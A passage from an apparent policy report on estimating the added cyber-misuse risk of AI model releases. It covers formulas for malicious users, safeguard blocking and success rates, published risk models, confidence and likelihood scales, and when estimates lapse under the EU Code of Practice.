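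The last two configurations differ only in M, so vetting alone accounts for the hundredfold gap between them. Even without classifiers, the vetted release adds far fewer attacks than the open agent with classifiers. The two would be equal only if 50 malicious users passed vetting (3.2 ÷ (0.8 × 0.08) = 50), which is 1 in 40 of the 2,000 vetted users and 25 times the expected number.

Four malicious users, instead of two, would be enough to make the vetted release riskier than open chat. The comparison also depends on the users' skill. If the two malicious users had a 0.10 chance of success without the model and 0.30 with it, the vetted release would add 2 × 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.32 attacks a year, more than open chat adds.

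The same risk can sound trivial or alarming depending on which event the estimator describes. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) makes this point about the chance that one interaction causes harm and the chance that at least one does so during a year. Open chat adds one successful attack per 1,000 malicious attempts, or one per 100 million users per year. But if the added attacks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%, for open chat and about 96% for the open agent.

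### Replacing single numbers with ranges

None of these inputs is known precisely. The table gives an illustrative range for each of the open agent's inputs and shows how the estimate of 3.2 changes when only that input varies.

| Input | Central value | Range | Added attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 200 | 20 to 2,000 | 0.32 to 32 |
| b | 0.8 | 0.9 to 0.6 | 1.6 to 6.4 |
| s | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 1.2 to 7.2 |
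| s0 | 0.02 | 0.04 to 0.01 | 2.4 to 3.6 |

M, the estimated number of malicious users, adds the most uncertainty to this estimate because it could be ten times too high or too low. Better data on M would narrow the estimate more than another round of capability tests.

Setting all four inputs to their most favourable values gives 0.02 attacks a year, and setting them all to their least favourable gives 152. Both extremes are very unlikely because they require four large errors in the same direction. A 90% range for the result is roughly 0.2 to 40 attacks a year, and M accounts for about 80% of the spread. This calculation assumes that each input's range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, that the inputs vary independently, and that each estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by the same factor.

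The average of that distribution is about 11, more than three times the central estimate, because the high values lie much further from the centre than the low ones. An estimator who wants the expected number of attacks should therefore average across the whole distribution, since putting the central value of each input into the formula gives too low an answer.

Which input matters most depends on the question. Open chat and the open agent have the same M, so the agent's estimated risk is 16 times as high whether there are 20 malicious users or 2,000. The baseline affects that comparison much more. If s0 were 0.025 instead of 0.02, the estimate for open chat would halve to 0.1, while the estimate for the agent would fall only to 3.0.

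When the open agent is compared with the vetted agent, s and s0 cancel out. The vetted release is riskier only if more than 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or a quarter, of malicious users pass vetting. An assessor can often judge whether that is plausible without knowing any of the inputs well, if the malicious users who pass are about as skilled as those who don't.

Estimators can use the top of a range to be cautious or the bottom to avoid needless restrictions. Either can be reasonable, but they should make the same choice for every configuration. Comparing a high estimate for the open agent with a low one for the vetted release would exaggerate how much vetting reduces risk.

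### Adding severity

Counting attacks gives a day's disruption at a small firm the same weight as a regional power cut. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring and regulating AI risk, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a specified period. To convert the number of added attacks into expected harm, an estimator multiplies it by D, the average harm per successful attack.

If D, the harm per attack, is an illustrative $2 million, the open agent adds $6.4 million of expected harm a year and the vetted agent adds about $0.26 million. But vetted users may have the skill to attack larger targets. If their attacks caused $50 million of harm each, the vetted agent would also add $6.4 million a year.

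The model may also make each attack more harmful, for example by helping the attacker find more valuable data. In that case, severity has to go inside the formula:

added harm per year = M × (1 − b) × (s × D − s0 × D0),

where D0 is the average harm of an attack without the model. If the open agent raised the harm from $2 million to $3 million per attack, its expected harm would be 200 × 0.2 × (0.10 × 3 − 0.02 × 2) = $10.4 million a year, instead of $6.4 million.

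The average harm per attack doesn't show whether there is a small chance of catastrophe. If one attack in a thousand causes $2 billion of harm and the rest cause none, the average is $2 million, the same as if every attack caused $2 million. A government would probably prepare for these two cases differently, so estimators should also give the chance that harm exceeds a stated level, at least in scenarios where mass casualties are possible.

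### Why the effects do not add

Measuring the effect of each feature separately and adding the results can underestimate their combined effect. Starting from open chat, lowering b to 0.8 would add 0.2 attacks a year and raising s to 0.10 would add 1.4, for a sum of 1.6. Making both changes would add 3.0, because the additional attempts that get through also benefit from the better tools.

One feature can also change several inputs. Tools raise s and may lower b, since agents often refuse less. In the example, an estimator who raises s for an agent but keeps the b measured in chat would get 1.6 attacks a year, half the correct figure.

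Repeated attempts lower the effective b. If the safeguards have an independent 80% chance of stopping each attempt, someone who tries five times has a 67% chance of getting past them at least once. The effective b is then 0.33, and the open agent adds about 10.8 attacks a year instead of 3.2. If the developer bans people after the first block and they cannot return, b stays near 0.8. If safeguards work mainly by causing delay, as in the model by Clymer and colleagues, b is higher against people who give up after a week than against a group that works for months.

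Using averages can underestimate the risk when the same people are both hard to block and good at using the model. Suppose 100 of the 200 malicious users are determined, with a b of 0.6 and a gain of 0.14 from the model. The other 100 are casual, with a b of 1 and a gain of 0.02. The average b is still 0.8 and the average gain 0.08, so the formula gives 3.2 attacks a year. But the determined group alone adds 100 × 0.4 × 0.14 = 5.6 attacks a year. Calculating each group separately and adding the results avoids this error.

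The formula also assumes that everyone in M would attack even without the release. Some people may try only because the model makes the attack look feasible. Their baseline is zero, so each of them who gets past the safeguards adds s instead of s − s0. If half of the open agent's 200 malicious users were in this group and gave up when blocked, the total would rise from 3.2 to 3.6.

*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) scores an agent's actions from 0 to 100 by taking a weighted average across dimensions such as privacy, security and human oversight. This can help an organisation decide which actions a person should review, as intended, but a score of this kind would be a poor measure of misuse risk. For a release with dangerous tools (0.9), weak safeguards (0.9) and no users (0), an equally weighted average gives 60 out of 100, which would count as high under *AURA*'s sample thresholds.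 Multiplying the three values gives zero, which is correct because nobody can misuse the release.

### SaferAI's models of cyber misuse

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, argues for models that trace the path from an AI system's capabilities to harm and combine benchmark scores, expert estimates, incident reports and red-team results. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, had already published one of the first such models for cyber misuse in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The model covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and follows the six-step method in SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

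Each scenario multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The first two together play the role of M. To estimate them, the researchers:

1. chose the scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method;
2. divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics that attackers use;
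3. estimated every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using crime data, case studies and expert review;
4. chose two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators of what an AI system can do;
5. asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty;
6. combined the answers into a distribution of yearly damage.

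An attack succeeds only if every included step succeeds. The experts estimated the chance of each step assuming the attacker had completed the one before. This avoids the five-step example's assumption that the steps are independent.

In a Delphi study, nine of 43 invited cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, in which criminals attack small firms with ransomware. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range, then gave revised estimates after discussing their reasons in a workshop. Each further scenario would have taken the experts weeks or months, so Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts for the other eight. The model also estimated the ransomware scenario, which allowed a comparison with the human experts' estimates.

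The estimates were combined in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each factor's probabilities depend on the factors that lead into it. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly drew a random value for each factor from the experts' ranges and multiplied the values together.

With the best AI systems of late 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The language model's explanation for the decreases was that current AI tools would hinder such capable attackers. But Murray and colleagues found that its ranges were often narrower than the baseline ranges, which by itself lowered the average. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help skilled attackers.

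In the ransomware scenario, the human experts estimated a much larger increase in damage than the language model did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied, small gaps in several of them produce a large gap in the result. If the model's estimates are similarly low elsewhere, the results for the other eight scenarios are too low.

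No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty. M dominates in the example above because its assumed range is so wide, and this may not hold in other scenarios.

SaferAI's models can't yet compare deployments because they assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system's capabilities, which amounts to setting b to 0. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets such access. That factor should multiply only the increase over the baseline, as 1 − b does, because a blocked attacker can still attack by other means.

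The results also describe older AI systems, the best of which solved 55% of the Cybench tasks. Scores have since reached about 93%, so for that benchmark the study's estimates for a system that can solve every task may be more relevant than its significantly lower estimates for the 2025 systems.

### A 2026 model that includes release conditions

The closest published parallel to the four-configuration example is *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which builds on SaferAI's method. It estimates how much cyber harm Claude Mythos Preview would add each year under five release conditions.

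One estimate starts from a figure of about $500 billion a year for the worldwide cost of cybercrime, divided among ten types of attack. It assumes that general access to the model through an API would increase the number of attacks of each type by between 2% and 20%. For ransomware against large companies, it assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, 10% more with it, a 60% success rate for the extra attempts, and $4 million of harm per success. The extra harm from this type of attack is therefore 50,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year. The total for all ten types is $67.9 billion a year.

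For each release condition, they scaled this figure by an exposure factor:

exposure = access × capability retained × throughput × detection failure + leakage.

Access corresponds roughly to M, and detection failure roughly to 1 − b. Leakage covers harm that bypasses the access controls. The table shows the results.

| Release condition | Exposure relative to the public API | Added harm per year |
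|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 200% | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 100% | $67.9 billion |
| API with safety filters | about 58% | $39.3 billion |
| API for trusted users | about 0.5% | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | close to 0% | under $0.01 billion |

The gap between public and trusted access is about 200-fold, but it does not independently support the hundredfold gap in the example, because Anterola and colleagues chose the exposure factors themselves and describe them as "uncited author priors". The ranking of the release conditions is therefore an assumption of their model. Their most careful choice is to vary exposure under trusted access with the attacker's skill, from 0.1% for the least skilled to 9% for states, which can pose as legitimate customers.

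Anterola and colleagues also calculated that exposure would have to fall to 1 ÷ 67.9, or about 1.5%, of its level under public access for the added harm to stay under $1 billion a year. An auditor can use this figure, like the 50 malicious users in the example, as a target that a vetting programme has to meet, without assuming that it does. The $1 billion comes from a Californian law that applies it to single incidents, so it is only a rough guide for a yearly total.

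The estimates depend on the cost of cybercrime, which could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, the estimated added harm stayed above $1 billion for public access and below it for trusted access. The trusted access result is fragile because the estimate reached $0.63 billion at the top of the range, where doubling the exposure factor would push it over the $1 billion limit.

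The total depends little on the model's most advanced skills. Almost three quarters of it comes from common crimes such as phishing, payment scams and simple malware. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in 6 of 10 runs, but a model that never completed it would still add $49.9 billion a year in the same calculation. The estimate leaves out any benefit to defenders, who already use AI widely against common crimes, according to Anterola and colleagues.

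Two choices affect the estimate in opposite directions. The 60% success rate for ransomware against large companies comes from the network test, but multiplying the estimates for the individual steps gives only 8.4%. Using 8.4% for these attacks would reduce the total for public access to about $52 billion. However, the estimate counts only the extra attacks. If the existing 50,000 ransomware attempts also succeeded 60% of the time instead of 50%, AI would add $32 billion through that type of attack alone, rather than $12 billion.

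### The objection of false precision

Calculations like these can make guesses look like measurements. The $67.9 billion figure has three significant digits, but it scales with an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of five in one direction and two in the other. Someone who sees only the total may give it more weight than a plain statement that the risk is high. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) treats as unresolved the question of how to convey uncertainty without settling too early on simplified scores. Numbers can also draw attention away from dangers that nobody knows how to quantify. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't handle entirely new kinds of attack.

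They reply that specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, which a purely qualitative assessment does not. Someone who calls the open agent a "moderate" risk is also making assumptions about the number of attackers and the strength of the safeguards, but nobody can check those assumptions unless they are stated. For example, Anterola and colleagues published two success rates for ransomware, 60% and 8.4%, and pointed out the conflict, so readers can see the sevenfold disagreement and work out how much it matters.

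This supports writing down every input more strongly than it supports relying on the total. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and consider them better suited to comparisons, such as which risks to address first. Comparisons also suit the formula, because uncertain inputs often cancel out when two configurations share them.

Sometimes there is too little evidence for even a rough total. Anterola and colleagues set up the same calculation for biological attacks but did not quantify the harm. Such attacks are so rare that there is almost no baseline, and no validated test covers the whole path from planning to release.

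## Stating the judgment, its confidence and when it lapses

An estimate of 3.2 added attacks a year applies to one configuration, one kind of attacker and one period, but people can easily quote the number without them. A conditional judgment keeps them together:

> The risk of this actor using this configuration to cause this harm over this period is at this level. Confidence in that level is high, moderate or low, based on this evidence. The judgment lapses if any of these conditions changes.

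The two judgments below follow this form and are about the same model weights. They use the invented figures for the open agent, and their evidence is also invented.

A criminal with modest programming skill who uses the agent with its safeguards off for up to eight hours has about a 10% chance (range 5 to 20%) of breaking into a mid-sized company's network. Confidence is high because the developer and an independent tester both ran trials with people of that skill and got similar results. The judgment lapses if the agent gains a tool, runs for longer than eight hours or gets further training.

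The agent, as released to 20 million users, will help criminals of this kind carry out about three successful break-ins a year (90% range 0.2 to 40) that they would not have managed without the release. Confidence is low because nobody has measured how many users are malicious, and red-teamers tested the safeguards for only two weeks. The judgment lapses if the developer loosens a safeguard or adds memory, if the agent passes 25 million users, if a working jailbreak becomes public, or if the first judgment lapses.

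### Why size and confidence need separate statements

The risk level describes what may happen, and the confidence label describes the evidence behind that estimate. Suppose two releases each add an estimated 3 attacks a year, with a range of 2 to 5 for one and 0.2 to 40 for the other. A regulator could reasonably act on the narrower estimate now, but might ask the developer to find out more about its users before acting on the wider one.

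Two organisations with long experience of this problem keep the scales for likelihood and confidence separate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, follows the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010). The panel still had two scales in 2022, according to *Uncertainty* (2022), a book chapter on its methods. US intelligence analysts follow ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The guidance note and the directive both define likelihood words numerically, but their definitions differ.

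| Likelihood | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually or almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not, or roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely, or almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

A 40% chance is "unlikely" on the ICD 203 scale for intelligence analysts and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC scale for climate scientists, so an assessor who uses these words should say which scale they come from. Numbers are better where the evidence allows them, as Mastrandrea and colleagues advise. Neither scale is much use for rare catastrophes, because yearly chances of 0.5% and 0.005% are both "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC scale and the lowest ICD 203 band starts at 1%.

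The IPCC has five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by judging the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and how much agreement there is within the evidence and among experts (low, medium or high). The level is not a probability. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report those two descriptions instead of a level. They should present findings with low confidence only in areas of major concern, which would surely include misuse that could kill many people, and should explain why they are presenting them.

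Under ICD 203, an analyst's confidence in a judgment may depend on the logic and evidence behind it, including the quantity and quality of the sources. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. The form above follows that rule.

Stating likelihood and confidence separately hasn't solved the problem for intelligence agencies. NIU (2024), a critique from the US National Intelligence University that draws on information up to April 2019, criticizes ICD 203 for never defining the confidence levels. Agencies used different criteria, and most products seemed to default to "moderate". The critique also calls likelihood and confidence "separate but not separable", since the same factors affect both. For example, it makes no sense to say with low confidence that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow.

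When an assessor calls a misuse risk negligible with low confidence, the expected risk can be much higher than the estimate. Suppose an analysis puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%, but there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is 1%. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1% ≈ 0.11%, about eleven times the original estimate. An assessor with weak evidence should therefore lower the confidence label, widen the range and usually raise the expected harm.

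### Choosing the label

An assessor can resist the drift to "moderate" by defining the labels before seeing any results. The inputs to the estimate are the number of malicious users, the blocking rate, the success rate and the baseline. One possible set of definitions is:

- **High:** testers have measured, in this configuration, every input that could move the risk to another level, and an independent tester got similar results.
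- **Moderate:** at least one of those inputs comes from a related configuration or only from the developer's own tests.
- **Low:** at least one of those inputs is mostly a guess.

If more than one definition fits, the lowest label applies, so confidence can differ between configurations of one model. With safeguards off, testers can run hundreds of trials and count the successes. The risk of a safeguarded release also depends on how untested attackers would perform and how many people will attempt misuse. For Fable 5.1, the largest outside test of the cyber safeguards took about 74 hours, and the number of people who will attempt misuse is unknown. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend rating a finding separately from any finding it depends on, so that readers can see when the model was measured well even if the estimate of its users is weak.

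A safeguarded release, such as a locked-down assistant for 50 known employees, may be easier to assess than the bare model, particularly in biology, where even Anthropic's helpful-only version sometimes refused or underperformed.

Confidence also depends on the claim. An assessor may have low confidence in the estimate of 3.2 attacks a year for the open agent but high confidence that the open agent poses more risk than open chat, because the unknown number of malicious users cancels out of the comparison. The assessor should state these as separate judgments, each with its own confidence label.

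Under the IPCC guidance, authors should assign no confidence level when the processes behind a variable are poorly known, and if the variable could either rise or fall, they should describe the conditions for each. This applies for now to the effect of notes kept between sessions, which may raise or lower misuse risk.

### What developers have said

Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 does not reach the company's CB-2 threshold. A model would cross that threshold if it could replace the few experts whose skill is the main barrier to developing novel chemical or biological weapons. The judgment is about what the weights can do, so Fable 5.1's extra safeguards don't affect it.

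It is harder to say which version the evidence covers. In one passage, Anthropic reports that all these evaluations used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. In its detailed account, it says that the automated CB-2 tests used that snapshot, but that red-teamers generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, with web search and research tools. The detailed account is more likely to be right. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses that kept the model below the threshold, such as poor strategic judgment, were somewhat worse in the earlier snapshot, and says this modestly reduces its confidence. Any resulting error would make Mythos 5.1 look less capable than it is, but the phrase "some uncertainty" leaves out that direction.

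The experts disagreed about how much the model helped. On a scale from 0 to 4, two chemistry experts rated it about a 3, as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. But nobody gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading expert, which is the level that matters for CB-2. An exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease points the other way, because graders couldn't reliably tell plans by general biologists using the model from plans by specialists using it.

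A fuller version of Anthropic's judgment might read: "With safeguards off and access to web search and research tools, Mythos 5.1 probably cannot replace a world-leading specialist for a well-resourced team developing a novel weapon. Confidence is moderate because several kinds of test support the judgment, but the red-teamers used an earlier version. The judgment lapses if the weaknesses disappear in tests of the final version or with a better scaffold." The judgment should mention the scaffold because Anthropic found that better harnesses and prompts partly corrected the weaknesses, although gaps in ideas and knowledge remained.

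Anthropic's wording on CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, varies within the same document. The summary says the model has CB-1 capabilities. The detailed section says this is difficult to establish with full confidence, so the company conservatively treats the model as having them. It then describes the remaining risk, with safeguards in place, as "low, but still not negligible". That judgment is about deployment, but it combines classifiers, exemptions for vetted users and protection against theft of the weights, so a reader can't tell how much of the risk comes from Fable 5.1's public users and how much from biologists with relaxed safeguards. A serious jailbreak would mostly affect the risk from public users, while a larger verification programme would mostly affect the risk from biologists.

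Two of Anthropic's judgments on risks other than misuse show different ways to report weaker evidence. For automated AI research, the company kept the risk at "low" but said it was less confident. For harm from misaligned models, it raised the risk from "very low" to "low" and said this was because it was more uncertain. Both are defensible, since weak evidence can raise the expected harm. But if a developer changes the level without giving the reason, readers may think it has found new evidence of danger.

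OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra became firmer over four weeks. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that after several days of internal evaluations the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. That phrase could mean a 2% chance or a 60% chance. It describes a precautionary rule, under which a developer treats a model as dangerous until evidence shows otherwise, as OpenAI had done with ChatGPT agent in biology. Such a rule is sensible when a mistake could cause serious harm, but the classification could last indefinitely, because no test can prove that a capability is absent. A developer should therefore say what evidence would lead it to withdraw the classification.

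On September 3, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra meets the Critical threshold and that, "with the right tools and access", it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The quoted condition on Astra's configuration is loose, and an outside assessor would want to know which tools and how much access it requires. The classification is also limited evidence of the risk from Astra's general release, because OpenAI planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work at first to a group of testers.

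### Changes that end an estimate

Each change to a deployment makes some measurements out of date but not others. The table lists common changes and the main work each one requires.

| Change | What to measure again | What usually still holds |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | Success and human labour with and without the tool; refusals and classifier blocks when the model uses it | The baseline |
| Longer runs or a larger budget | Success at the new limit, and whether it is still rising there; whether monitoring acts in time | The number of users |
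| Memory that persists between sessions | Completion of long projects; the share that finish without a timely flag | Success within one session |
| Removed or loosened safeguard | The share of attempts stopped, with attackers who can adapt | Success of unblocked attempts |
| Shorter data retention | Detection of projects spread over several sessions | Refusals and immediate blocks |
| Wider user group | Number of users, malicious share and mix of skills | Success and blocking for each type of attacker |
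| Released or stolen weights | Worst-case success with further training and the best available tools; who can afford to run the model | The baseline |
| Further training by the developer | The upper bound, refusals and classifier performance | The baseline, and the number of users if access is unchanged |

Some of these changes affect more than one input, so the last column is only a starting point. A developer can't take back released weights, so it has to run the worst-case test before release.

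An estimate can also lapse when the developer has changed nothing. A published jailbreak lowers the blocking rate. A stronger downloadable model raises the baseline, so the release may add less risk than before, in which case an old estimate would overstate the added risk.

A new product can change several inputs to a risk estimate at once. On September 29, 2026, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card that covers "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. The launch estimates of success over long runs and detection across sessions may not hold for an always-on agent, so an assessor should look for new measurements of both before applying the launch estimate to dots.

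### Reassessment under the Code of Practice

Measure 7.2 of the EU Code of Practice (Samwald and colleagues) requires signatories to justify in their report to the AI Office why the risk is acceptable, with details of the safety margin. They must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions serve the same purpose as the last sentence of a conditional judgment.

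Under Measure 1.2, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, between full assessments. They choose and justify the trigger points for these evaluations, which they can define by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computing power during use, or affordances. Giving the model a browser or opening it to the public could therefore be a trigger point. The lighter evaluations need not meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluation. If the results are worrying, the signatory broadens the assessment or repeats the full process.

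Measure 7.6 requires signatories to update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The examples are:

- one of the conditions listed under Measure 7.2 has come true;
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training, more tools or more computing power during use;
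- people's use of the model, or its integration into other systems, has changed or will change materially;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
- new developments suggest that the old assessment is materially inaccurate, such as much better test methods.

If the signatory deliberately changes the model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the reassessment and the report before putting the change on the market. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time". It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

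One of the three exceptions to the six-month rule applies if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed since the last report. The exception doesn't mention safeguards or user numbers, so read literally, it could cover a release whose safeguards had weakened or whose users had doubled. The general duty would still apply if the change materially undermined the justification, but the signatory is the first to judge whether it did. Assessors should therefore check safeguards and user numbers on a fixed schedule, even when the capabilities look unchanged.

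The second exception covers a model that the signatory will replace with a more capable one within a month. The third covers a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" under Appendix 2.2 when compared with a safe reference model. The signatory compares the two models' risk scenarios, benchmark scores and other known differences, and adds a safety margin for missing information and measurement error. The signatory must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The reference model must also have passed a full assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code appeared. If it later loses its status as a safe reference model, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped.

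Comparing each new model with a fully assessed one stops small increases in risk from building up unnoticed. If each of ten updates raises an attacker's success rate by 5% of its previous value, each increase looks negligible, but together they raise the rate by 63%. For the same reason, assessors should compare a new configuration with the last one that was fully assessed, not with the previous version.

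### Setting limits in advance

Developers may object that they change prompts, tools and classifiers too often to reassess the risk each time. If every edit invalidated the estimate, no estimate would stay valid for longer than it took to produce, and staff would soon treat reassessment as a formality. The Code partly addresses this objection, since signatories need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

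The assessor can decide beforehand how far the configuration may change before the estimate lapses, then test settings somewhat more permissive than the product's. If the agent may run for eight hours and testers let it run for twelve, the developer can later extend the limit to ten hours without a new test. Testers can also include tools that the developer expects to add within a few months.

The limits have to hold when several inputs change together. For the open agent, suppose the developer will accept a central estimate of up to 6.4 added attacks a year, twice the present figure. Any one of these changes would take the estimate exactly to that ceiling:

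- malicious users rise from 200 to 400;
- the blocking rate falls from 0.8 to 0.6;
- the success rate rises from 0.10 to 0.18.

If all three inputs reached their limits together, the result would be 400 × 0.4 × 0.16 = 25.6 attacks a year, four times the ceiling. Tighter limits of 250 malicious users, a blocking rate of 0.76 and a success rate of 0.115 give 250 × 0.24 × 0.095 = 5.7, so the estimate stands even if every input reaches its limit.

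The limits must also be observable. Nobody can count malicious users, so the developer would track total users instead and reassess at 25 million, assuming the malicious share stays the same. A light check of 100 attempts can't detect a rise in the success rate from 0.10 to 0.115, because chance alone could easily produce anything from 4 to 16 successes at the old rate. A limit on tools and running time, with the success rate measured at that limit, is more dependable than a limit on the success rate itself.

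Wide limits reduce later reassessment but require more testing at the start, because testers have to cover settings that nobody uses yet. They also produce a higher risk estimate, which might hold back a release that is safe as it stands. Someone outside the company should review the limits before release, because a developer that wants to avoid reassessment could set them so wide that nothing would ever cross them. The developer should also set an expiry date for the judgment, because new jailbreaks and better scaffolds appear while the configuration stays the same. Six months would match the Code, but may be too long for cyber misuse, where capabilities have recently changed faster than that.

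When an estimate lapses, the old number can bias the new one. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups anchor on earlier values and become overconfident in a shared view, and suggest that members write down their own assessments before any discussion. In a reassessment, it would also help to do this before looking up the previous figure. Under ICD 203, analysts should explain how a judgment differs from the last one, and the Code requires a changelog with the reasons for each update. These explanations help readers tell whether the risk itself changed or only the evidence about it.
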